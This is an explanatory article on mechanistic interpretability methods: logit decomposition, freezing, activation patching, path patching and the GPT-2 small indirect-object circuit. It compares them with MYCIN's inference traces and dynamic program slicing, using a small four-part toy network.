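# Tracing a Language Model's Answer Back Through Its Layers: Backward Traces, Activation Patching and Direct Logit Attribution

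## The parts of a transformer that add up to an answer

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in a text and computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next, and the model picks its answer from those scores. Mechanistic interpretability studies what the network computes along the way, and one of its long-standing problems is identifying which parts of the network an answer came from. Direct logit attribution measures what a part adds directly to the answer's score. Activation patching swaps a part's output for its output on another prompt and measures how much the answer changes. A backward trace starts from the score and assigns it, layer by layer, to the parts that supplied it, much as a rule-based program can list the rules behind a conclusion. These methods often give different results for the same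 network. Understanding why requires knowing how a transformer builds up a score, which one example sentence can show.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, performs a task they called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence containing two names and has to complete it with the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The usual example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use it, partly because they can list all of its parts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to both the model and this task.

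### From the prompt to the logits

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each name in the sentence is a single token. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector (768 numbers in GPT-2 small), and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, and every later part of the network adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way the layers exchange information.

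GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each consists of 12 attention heads followed by an MLP layer. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. In a decoder-only transformer such as GPT-2, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. For the last position, the word "to", the head computes a query vector from the stream there and a key vector from the stream at every position so far. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and converts the results into attention weights, which are positive numbers that sum to 1. The head's output at position *i* is then

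output*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *aᵢⱼ* · *xⱼ* · W_OV

where *xⱼ* is the residual vector at position *j* after normalisation, *aᵢⱼ* is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and W_OV is a learned matrix that fixes what the head copies and in which direction it writes. Suppose a head gives most of its weight at "to" to the token "Mary", and its matrix preserves the identity of names. It will then add a vector that stands for "Mary" to the stream at the end of the sentence.

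A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix to get an input for each of its neurons, passes each input through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the resulting activations by a second matrix to get the vector it adds to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes this output as a sum over neurons, in which each neuron's activation multiplies a fixed vector specific to that neuron. We can therefore treat either the whole MLP layer or a single neuron as a component.

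The model normalises the input to each attention layer and each MLP layer, and normalises the vector once more after the last layer. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Llama models use RMSNorm, a variant that does not subtract the mean.

The model's last matrix, the unembedding, has one column for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-2. The dot product of the final normalised vector at "to" with the column for "Mary" is the logit of "Mary". A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

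### The logit as a sum

No component ever overwrites the residual stream. A component can cancel what an earlier one wrote, but only by adding the negative of it. The final vector at the last position is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of 144 attention heads plus the outputs of 12 MLP layers, which makes 157 vectors if one leaves out the constant bias terms. A dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, so if one sets the final normalisation aside for a moment,

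logit(Mary) = Σ*c* (output of component *c*) · *u*(Mary)

where *u*(Mary) is the unembedding column for "Mary". Some of the 157 numbers are negative. Ferrando and colleagues give this decomposition for decoder-only transformers in general, and it has not gone out of date. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define the residual stream of their models, Llama 3.1 8B among them, as the same running sum.

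A component can also write to the stream without directly affecting the answer. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly use a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, at least in models with wide streams. Layers can use the other dimensions to pass information to each other. If a head writes only to those other dimensions, its term in the sum above is zero, even if later components depend heavily on it.

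### Where linearity ends, and freezing

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that this sum does not make the network linear, and that one cannot predict the effect of removing a component by deleting its term. If one adds a vector to the stream at some layer, the stream further on does not equal its old value plus that vector, because every later component receives a different input and writes something else. The note also points out that even a network with no residual stream is "linear" in its earlier layers in the same empty sense, with a weight of 1 on the last layer and 0 on the others. The objection seems right, and it means that the sum describes a run that has already taken place but does not guarantee what would have happened in another.

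The nonlinear parts of a transformer are the attention weights, the MLP neurons and the normalisation. An attention head computes queries and keys from the residual stream, takes their products, and applies a softmax to get the attention weights. An MLP neuron applies a nonlinear activation function to its input. Normalisation divides the stream by a quantity that depends on the whole vector, so each component's output affects the scaling of every other component's output.

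Freezing handles all of these in the same way: one runs the model on the prompt, records the problematic quantities, and then treats them as constants. Elhage and colleagues introduce it for attention as a thought experiment in which the model runs twice, with the attention weights from the first run imposed on the second. In the attention-only models they studied, with normalisation left out, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens. Arora and colleagues freeze the attention weights as well as the denominator of RMSNorm and the gating factor inside the neurons' activation function.

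The activation function SiLU multiplies a neuron's input *x* by σ(*x*), a number between 0 and 1 that grows with *x*. Suppose one earlier component adds 3 to the input and another adds −1. The input is then 2, σ(2) is about 0.88, and the neuron's output is about 1.76. If we hold the factor at 0.88, the output is just the input times a constant, so we can split it into 2.64 from the first component and −0.88 from the second, which add up to 1.76. But if the second component had been absent, the input would have been 3, the factor would have risen to about 0.95, and the output would have been about 2.86 instead of 2.64.

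So freezing does not change the run being studied. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that holding LayerNorm's standard deviation constant leaves the computed result the same and allows each part of the input to be passed through the layer separately. The result is a linear function that agrees with the model on this prompt but may differ from it on any other. This function also does not explain why the frozen quantities took the values they did, which matters most for attention.

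With normalisation, the gap between a component's credit and the effect of removing it can be large. Suppose the final stream has two entries, and the model divides it by its length and reads off the first entry as the answer. One component writes (6, 0) and another writes (0, 8), so the length is 10 and the answer is 0.6. If the length is frozen at 10, the first component gets credit for all of the 0.6 and the second for none. But removing the second component reduces the length to 6 and raises the answer to 1.

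Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error that comes from freezing the normalisation scale. Using 1,000 text sequences, they subtracted each head's output in GPT-2 small from the final residual vector, recomputed the last normalisation, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change calculated using a frozen scale. On average the two differed by 49% of the typical size of the true change, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. They then replaced the standard deviations in the model with fixed averages, one normalisation layer at a time, with further training in between. The resulting model predicts text only slightly worse, and its discrepancy was zero, which isolates the final normalisation as the cause. The attention weights and neurons remain as nonlinear as before.

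### Why the logit difference is the usual score

A logit on its own is an awkward thing to explain. If one adds the same number to every logit, the softmax returns the same probabilities, so, as Ferrando and colleagues note, logits have no absolute scale. A component that adds 5 to "Mary" may be adding 5 to everything. Researchers therefore usually explain the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one:

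logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln( *p*(Mary) / *p*(John) )

The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is also a dot product with the final vector, along the direction *u*(Mary) − *u*(John), so it too decomposes into 157 terms. The order of subtraction is a convention. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods that includes the same task, describes the difference in the opposite order, so a positive value there favours "John".

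*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives several reasons for using the logit difference. The subtraction cancels whatever raises both names equally, such as a component that only detects that a name should come next. The logit difference also captures partial effects that don't change the top token. And it is nearly linear in the residual stream, unlike probabilities. For example, a component that lowers the logit of any repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other components have written. If the two names were the only possible tokens, the same component would raise the probability of "Mary" from 50% to 73% when the two logits were equal, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% when the logit of "Mary" was already 4 higher.

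A limitation of the logit difference is that it compares only the two names. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which on a single prompt would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but its mean probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* uses a stricter count, in which the right name has to be the model's actual answer, and GPT-2 small succeeds on 79.7% of prompts. Explaining the logit difference therefore explains why "Mary" scores higher than "John", but it may leave out much of the reason why the model produced a name at all.

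Many methods also compare the model's runs on two prompts. The clean run uses the prompt under study, and the contrast run uses a similar prompt with a different answer. For example, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right continuation. For the contrast run, Wang and colleagues often used sentences with three unrelated names instead, which have no single right answer.

### A network of four parts

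GPT-2 small is too large to check a method's results by hand. The following network has four parts, no attention and no normalisation, and it keeps just enough of the structure above for the methods to give different results.

Part A copies the input, which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the contrast run, and writes it where the unembedding does not read. Part B reads A and writes 2A to the answer. Part C is a backup that reads B and writes max(0, 1.5 − B) to the answer, so it is zero when B is at least 1.5 and makes up part of the loss when B is smaller. Part D always writes 1. The answer's score is B + C + D.

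| Part | Output | Writes to the answer? | Clean run | Contrast run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the input | no | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2A | yes | 2 | 0 |
| C | max(0, 1.5 − B) | yes | 0 | 1.5 |
| D | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Score | B + C + D | | 3 | 2.5 |

Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that behave much like the backup C, copying the right name to the output only after the experimenters had disabled the heads that normally do it.

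The score of 3 came directly from B and D. B wrote 2 of it by doubling what A supplied, though A itself wrote nothing to the answer. D wrote the remaining 1 and would have done so on any input. C wrote nothing in the clean run, but in the contrast run it made up for most of the 2-point drop in B's output, so the score fell by only 0.5.

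## What a trace of an inference is, and how far a neural network has one

The idea of tracing an answer back to what produced it is older than the transformer. It comes from expert systems, programs that held a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Researchers at Stanford University built the best known, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating bacterial infections. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes MYCIN as explaining a decision by exposing the "inference trace" that led to it. Such a trace records the steps a program took to reach one conclusion, linked so that a reader can follow them back to the facts the program started from.

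### How MYCIN answered HOW and WHY

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To find the identity of an organism, it collected the rules that could conclude something about it and tried them in turn. If a rule's condition needed a fact MYCIN did not yet have, finding that fact became a new goal, and MYCIN tried further rules or asked the physician. MYCIN recorded this search as a tree with one node per goal, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node held the question MYCIN had asked or the rules it had tried, whether each rule had succeeded, and the reason for any failure.

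In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN goes one step up the tree and prints rule 37. Under this rule, because the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, there is strong evidence (0.8, where 1 is certainty) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria, if the patient did not acquire it in hospital. When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN goes up another step and prints rule 3, which uses the family to identify the organism.

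The HOW command goes down the tree. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, MYCIN cites rule 27. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the question number. MYCIN could print its rules in English because their writers had built them from 60 primitive functions, each with a template for translation.

### An accurate trace that explains little

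William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students, and found that the explanations taught them surprisingly little. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under 8. The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule contains neither step, so MYCIN could report that it had applied the rule but not why the rule was right. Experts leave such steps out because they are the same in every case. Physicians very often couldn't justify rules they followed when Clancey's group asked them to.

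Some conditions in MYCIN's rules were not medical reasons. One rule applies if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic, but the age condition only reflects an assumption that children are not alcoholics. The two conditions look alike in the printed rule. MYCIN also tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them, so the order of its questions was partly accidental. A successor, NEOMYCIN, stored problem-solving strategies explicitly so that its explanations could include them. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), nobody at first considered the missing justifications a defect, because getting any readable explanation from a recorded trace was already a substantial advance.

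The trace was still true, since the rules it listed had produced the conclusion. But listing the steps behind a conclusion doesn't explain why they are good steps, and a backward trace of a transformer can at best list them. A perfect account of which heads raised the logit of "Mary" would not explain why training produced heads that copy names. A trace also takes the frozen attention weights as given, which leaves a gap rather like MYCIN's unexplained order of questions.

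### Slicing a program

The backward slice, from software engineering, is a closer analogue than MYCIN. When a program prints a wrong value, a backward slice starts at that value and keeps only the statements that affected it. A static slice keeps every statement that could affect the value on some input, and a dynamic slice keeps those that affected it in one run.

Agrawal and Horgan (1990), in *Dynamic Program Slicing*, use a program that reads a number X and computes Y by one of three formulas, depending on whether X is negative, zero or positive. The static slice for Y contains the statement that reads X, two tests and all three formulas. When X is −1, the dynamic slice contains only the statement that reads X, the first test and the first formula. To find the dynamic slice, one marks each dependency between statements as it arises during the run, then follows the marked dependencies back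 from the printed value. Loops complicate this because a statement may depend on different things each time it runs, but a single pass through a transformer has no loops. The dynamic slice includes the test that selected the formula, the kind of step that a trace with frozen attention leaves out.

Korel and Laski (1988) had introduced the idea two years earlier in *Dynamic Program Slicing*, with a stricter requirement: the slice must be a program that runs and gives the same value on the same input. The whole program always qualifies, several smaller slices may qualify too, and no general procedure can find the smallest. Binkley and Gallagher note in *Program Slicing* that a dynamic slice, though smaller than a static one, holds only for the input of that run.

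A dynamic slice lists what produced a value in a particular run, so it can also leave out things the value depended on. In one of Korel and Laski's examples, a sorting program receives the numbers 2 and 4, which are already in order. The slice for the second number contains only the statement that reads the input and the statement that prints the output, because nothing wrote to that number in between. The slice omits the comparison of the two numbers, although the program would have swapped them if the comparison had come out the other way. The backup part C in the four-part network is in the same position, since it wrote nothing in the clean run only because B had written enough.

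### NNSlicer

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, carried dynamic slicing over to neural networks with a tool called NNSlicer. They applied it to convolutional networks, which classify images, and not to transformers. NNSlicer first runs the whole training set through the network and records each neuron's average activation. It then runs the image under study and subtracts the average from each activation, which leaves a difference Δ for every neuron. Finally it works backwards from the output neuron. If neuron *n* computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the *i*-th neuron feeding it gets the local score

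local score*ᵢ* = *Cₙ* · Δ*yₙ* · *wᵢ* · Δ*xᵢ*

where *Cₙ* is the score that *n* has already received, *yₙ* is its activation, *xᵢ* is the *i*-th input and *wᵢ* is the weight on the connection. NNSlicer discards the smallest local scores, up to a threshold, and keeps only the sign of each of the others. Every neuron thus collects a total of +1s and −1s, and the neurons and connections with a non-zero total make up the slice.

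In the four-part network, we can treat the clean run and the contrast run as the whole training set, start with +1 at the answer, and ignore the threshold. In the clean run, the answer is 0.25 above its average, B is 1 above, C is 0.75 below and D is exactly at its average. B therefore gets +1, C gets −1 and D gets 0. B passes +1 back to A, and C passes nothing back because its input is below zero. The slice leaves out D, although D added 1 of the answer's 3 points, and includes C, which added nothing. NNSlicer's scores therefore explain why the answer differs from its average, but they don't show where the 3 points came from.

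Zhang and colleagues tested the slices on three practical tasks. The first was detecting adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. They trained a decision tree on 10,000 ordinary images to predict an image's class from its slice, then flagged any image for which the tree and the network disagreed. Over 17 kinds of attack on a small network, this method caught every adversarial image, and on average 83% of the images it flagged were adversarial. An earlier method that also extracts paths through the network caught them all too, but only 67% of the images it flagged were adversarial. The test paired each successful attack with its unaltered original, so the 83% figure means that Zhang and colleagues' method wrongly flagged about one ordinary image in five. At that rate, most of its flags would be wrong in real use, where attacks are rare.

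The second task was to shrink a network so that it handled only some of its ten classes. After the researchers removed the 55% of weights that contributed least to the classes they wanted to keep, accuracy on those classes was still around 80% without retraining. Accuracy on the other classes fell much further, so the slices picked out weights that matter for particular classes. In the third task, the researchers hid half of the weights from an attacker who tried to recover the network by retraining it. With NNSlicer's choice of weights, the attacker's accuracy on the protected classes stayed below 10%, compared with over 30% for every other selection method.

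These results are good evidence that the slices contain information about classes, but weaker evidence that the slice for one image lists what produced that image's answer. A decision tree can detect a pattern that regularly accompanies the answer "cat" whether or not the pattern caused it, and the other two tasks concern whole classes of images. The method was also slow. On a network with 11 million parameters, it took about nine minutes for one image, or 45 seconds per image in batches.

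Later work on slicing has mostly had engineering aims. *NeuSemSlice* (2024) identifies critical neurons to decide which to keep or retrain during model maintenance. *IRepair* (Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues, 2025) aims to make language models less toxic by retraining only the layers responsible, and argues that slicing by activation values doesn't carry over to transformers. In its example, one token has a query of −3 and another has a key of −5. Their product is 15, the largest score in the row, so nearly all of the first token's attention goes to the second even though both numbers are negative. The sign or size of an activation is therefore a poor guide to its importance. *IRepair* instead measures how sensitive the model's loss on toxic text is to each layer's parameters, and retrains the most sensitive layer at each step.

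The example shows that NNSlicer lacks a rule for attention, but such a rule may still be possible. None of NNSlicer's five operations multiplies one activation by another, and Zhang and colleagues say that extending the tool to other architectures means adding rules for new operations. Imtiaz and colleagues replace NNSlicer with a method that ranks layers. This is useful for repair, but it isn't a trace because it doesn't link one layer to the next.

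### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

A MYCIN rule either fired or failed, and although certainty factors allowed for partial evidence, a failed rule added nothing. Similarly, a statement is either in a slice or outside it. In a neural network, as Zhang and colleagues note, almost every neuron affects every output at least a little, which is why they needed scores and a threshold. The logit difference in GPT-2 small has 157 terms, and there is no reason to expect many to be exactly zero. Any short list of responsible components therefore depends on the threshold a researcher chooses, and the terms below it may matter together. A hundred terms of 0.02 would add up to 2, more than half of the average logit difference of 3.56.

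MYCIN wrote its tree while it ran. A neural network produces no such tree, but a researcher can save every activation and so have a complete record of the run. That record doesn't show how to divide credit for the answer among the network's parts. Suppose some part of the network multiplies 3 by 4 and gets 12. A program slice would keep both factors without dividing credit between them. A method that assigns credit has to divide the 12, and the arithmetic doesn't determine how. Freezing either factor gives all 12 to the other, while an even split gives 6 to each, and all of these divisions add up correctly. Two researchers can therefore get different traces from identical recordings, which could not have happened with MYCIN's tree.

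MYCIN's steps also came with labels, so a physician could read rule 37 and disagree with it. Zhang and colleagues describe neurons as usually meaningless mathematical operators, and an attention head's output in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. Someone has to work out what such a vector stands for, and can get it wrong even if the trace that led to it is right. Attribution graphs are meant to reduce this problem by tracing through learned features, which are easier to label than neurons. Clancey's experience suggests that even good labels would leave much unexplained, as they did in MYCIN.

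Agrawal and Horgan describe a dynamic slice as isolating the unique thread of computation behind a value. In MYCIN, a conclusion could have several sources of support at once. In one consultation, three rules supported the conclusion that an organism was *E. coli*, raising the certainty to 0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74, on top of a weaker suggestion from the physician. A trace can therefore include parallel contributions, which a transformer easily combines by summing them.

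Redundancy is harder to trace, because a backup that has not acted makes no contribution. MYCIN's tree recorded which rules failed and why, and a similar entry for the four-part network would say that C was inactive because B was above 1.5. But GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons at every token position, so a list of all the inactive ones would be useless. Finding out which of them would have taken over requires changing something and running the model again.

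### What a backward trace has to do

The phrase "inference trace", when applied to a neural network, is an analogy with programs such as MYCIN, not the name of a single method. It can be confusing because "inference" in machine learning also means running a trained model. The methods researchers use to trace answers through a network have their own names, such as information flow routes. "Causal tracing", despite its name, is a form of activation patching.

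The comparison with MYCIN and with slicing suggests that a backward trace should explain a particular score using the values from the run that produced it. It should move only along connections that exist, so that each component receives credit through something that read its output. It should continue until it reaches the prompt or a constant, as MYCIN's HOW answers ended at something the physician had said. Direct logit attribution takes only the first step of such a trace. The logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the network, shows how the answer develops from layer to layer but does not link components to each other.

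The scores should also satisfy conservation, or the method should report how much of the answer it has left out. NNSlicer doesn't meet this requirement, because a total of +1s and −1s doesn't measure an amount of the answer. In the four-part network, a trace that conserves the score passes B's 2 points back through A to the input and assigns the remaining point to D, which is constant.

The three ways of dividing 12 show that conservation alone is too weak, so we must also test a trace against the model's behaviour. Korel and Laski's requirement that a slice must run and reproduce the value is a good basis for such a test. If we keep A, B and D and fix C at zero, the answer in the clean run is still 3, so the trace passes. In the contrast run, the trace fails because the same reduced network gives 1 instead of 2.5.

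A backward trace also differs from the reasoning that many language models write out before an answer. MYCIN's explanations were text too, but the program generated them from its record of the rules it had tried. A language model generates its written reasoning token by token, just as it generates the answer, and nothing in that process requires the text to describe the activations behind the answer. The written steps can still influence the answer, because they become part of the input for later tokens. A backward trace can then measure how much of the answer's score came through each step, as it does for the words of the prompt.

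## Causal effect: activation patching and its gradient approximations

A backward trace can't measure a component's causal effect, which is the difference to the answer when someone changes the component's output and runs the model again. For any component *c*,

effect of *c* = score in the clean run − score in the same run with *c*'s output replaced

The model recomputes everything after *c*, so the effect includes whatever later components do in response. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's "contribution" as the size of this effect, averaged over many pairs of prompts. In a backward trace, "contribution" means a share of the score instead. In the four-part network, B's share of the clean score is 2, but its effect is only 0.5, because the backup C restores the other 1.5.

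### Three runs and a score

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from a run on another prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt (the clean run) and save every component's output, then run it on the Colosseum prompt (the contrast run). For the patched run, they use the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the output of the component under test with its output from the clean run and let the rest of the model continue as usual. If the model now answers "Paris", the saved output carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer. Repeating the patched run for each component shows where in the network that information matters.

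Prompts differ in how strongly the model prefers one answer, so Zhang and Nanda normalise the result. With LD for the logit difference,

normalised score = (LD patched − LD contrast) / (LD clean − LD contrast)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the contrast run and 2 in the patched run. The patch recovered 6 of the 8 points, so the component scores 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean value.

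Scores can also fall outside this range, as when a component works against the right answer and scores below 0. In one model, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports scores of about 1.2 after replacing the whole state at the adjective and verb positions of sentences about sentiment. The paper also proves that the score is exactly 1 if the patched states cover every route from the prompt to the answer, so the unpatched positions in that model must have pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

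### Needed or enough

Zhang and Nanda use denoising, which puts clean values into the contrast run. Noising puts contrast values into the clean run. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, denoising tests whether an output is enough to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour requires it. The two tests can give opposite results.

If the right answer requires clean information from two components at once, noising either one breaks the answer, so noising finds both. Denoising either one alone doesn't restore the answer, because the other still has its contrast value. If clean information from either component is enough, denoising finds both, but noising finds neither, because the untouched component keeps the answer right.

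*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) expresses the same point as an equation. The paper splits the full difference between the clean and contrast runs into three terms:

full difference = effect through *c* alone + effect through everything else alone + interaction

Denoising measures the effect through *c* alone, while noising measures that effect plus the interaction. If the full difference is 1, the three terms are 0, 0 and 1 when the answer needs both components, and 1, 1 and −1 when either one is enough.

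Denoising also tends to favour late components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there recognises the pair. With a contrast prompt of random words, denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already reflects its clean inputs. Restoring the head alone isn't enough, because "Peace" is still missing. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words.

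In the four-part network, the interaction is zero for every part, so both patching directions give the same effect. Setting A to its contrast value in the clean run reproduces the contrast run, so the score falls from 3 to 2.5 and A's effect is 0.5. Setting B to 0 has the same result. Setting C to 1.5 while B stays at 2 raises the score to 4.5, so C's effect is −1.5. D is the same in both runs, so its effect is 0.

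These effects don't satisfy conservation, because they add up to −0.5 rather than to the clean score of 3 or the 0.5 difference between the two runs. A and B each account for the entire difference because one feeds the other. D has an effect of zero even though it adds one point to the score. C's large negative effect comes from an output that C never produces while B is at 2.

### Zero, average or another prompt

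Ablation also replaces a component's output, to remove the information it carries. The simplest version, zero ablation, sets the output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the usual output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in GPT-2 small, so they used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across those prompts.

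The choice of prompts to average over therefore matters. Every indirect-object sentence repeats a name, so an average over them would preserve the fact that a name is repeated, and the model could still use it. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging over sentences with three unrelated names. They averaged separately for each sentence template to keep the grammatical role of each position fixed.

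A third option is to use the output from another prompt, which is the same as noising. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends it for most purposes, because it tends to keep the model closer to states it normally reaches and lets the experimenter choose which fact to change. For "The Colosseum is in", using a prompt about the Louvre shows where the model handles the landmark, and using an Italian translation shows where it represents the language. This method misses components that do the same thing on both prompts, however important they are.

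The three kinds of ablation have the following effects in the clean run of the four-part network. The averages are over the clean and contrast runs.

| Part | Set to zero | Set to average | Set to contrast value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 |

D has an effect only under zero ablation, which removes its constant output along with any information about the prompt. Zero ablation leaves C unchanged because its clean output is already zero, so C has an effect only under the other two methods. A claim about a component's effect is therefore incomplete without the replacement value.

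### Direct and total effect

Ordinary patching changes a component's output for everything that takes it as input, so it measures the total effect. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes this as intervening on a node of the model's causal diagram. Intervening on a single edge instead measures the direct effect, because only the chosen downstream component receives the new value.

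In the four-part network, if we send B's contrast value to the answer while C still reads the clean value, the score falls from 3 to 1, so B's direct effect is 2. If we instead send the contrast value only to C, C rises to 1.5 and the score rises to 4.5, an effect of −1.5. These two effects add up to B's total effect of 0.5. A has no direct effect because it writes nothing to the answer.

Wang and colleagues introduced this technique for language models as path patching. They run the model on the clean prompt but, along chosen paths from a head, substitute the head's output from the contrast prompt. Their "direct" paths can go through MLP layers but not other attention heads, so they measure a broader effect than the strict direct effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses a stricter version, which swaps the component's output just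 before the final normalisation, where no later component can read it. The indirect effect is then the total effect minus the direct effect.

The method extends to any set of paths. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) copies every part of the network whose output feeds several later parts, so that each path has its own copy of the input. An experimenter can then use the contrast prompt as the input to some paths and the clean prompt as the input to the others. The result is a deterministic version of the path-specific effect that Judea Pearl defined in the study of causation.

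### Working back from "Mary"

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They started at the logits and worked backwards. At each step they looked for attention heads that directly influenced the ones they had already found, then studied what the new heads attended to and what they wrote to the residual stream.

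Wang and colleagues began by patching the path from each head at the last position to the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer followed by the head, both counted from zero), raised the logit difference. On average, these heads give 59% of their attention to "Mary". To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name mover heads.

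Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lowered the logit difference. These negative name mover heads also attend to names, but write in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces the training loss when those predictions are wrong.

Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 with a large effect. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues called these four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the last clause, "John". A trace that freezes attention weights would attribute none of this effect to these heads, because the effect occurs entirely through the queries.

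The S-inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "John", but the information they pass on includes the position of the first. To find where they get that position, Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the heads' values and found four more heads at the second "John". Two are duplicate token heads, which attend to the first "John". The other two are induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John". Induction heads depend on previous token heads, which store at each word the identity of the previous one, so the position of "went" holds the information that "John" came before it.

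Wang and colleagues also patched the duplicate token and induction heads with their outputs from other sentences. Outputs from sentences with the repeated name in a different position lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position caused less than 8% of that drop. So these heads mainly pass on where the repeated name is, and very little about which name it is.

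To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues disabled all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which behave like part C, had taken over. They selected the eight heads with the largest direct influence after the knockout and called them backup name movers. Four closely resemble the ordinary name movers. The others behave differently, and one tends to copy "John". Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout, which disables random parts of a model during training, encouraged such backups. Because of this self-repair, a small total effect doesn't show that a component was inactive.

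The resulting circuit contains 26 heads and keeps 87% of the logit difference when mean ablation removes the heads outside it. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating both names should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. Inserting a sentence that repeated "John" produced only 0.4% errors, so the increase did not come from merely adding a sentence. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

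The account leaves out most of what the MLP layers do. Disabling any single MLP layer after the first left the model performing well, but disabling all of them together made it unable to do the task. The search also depended on people to choose which paths to follow and to interpret each group of heads. The search proceeds backwards like a trace, but each step measures an effect rather than dividing up a score.

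### How much the set-up matters

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the many choices involved in activation patching affect the result. They compared two ways of making the contrast prompt. Token replacement swaps a key word for a similar one, as with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Gaussian noise, the method originally used in causal tracing, keeps the prompt but adds random numbers to the embeddings of the key tokens, with a spread three times that of the embeddings.

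On 145 pairs of factual prompts, they patched groups of five neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL. Gaussian noise produced a clear peak in the patching effect around layer 16, which earlier research had taken as evidence that the model recalls facts in its early-to-middle MLP layers. With token replacement, the peak almost disappeared. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, token replacement gave the sharper result.

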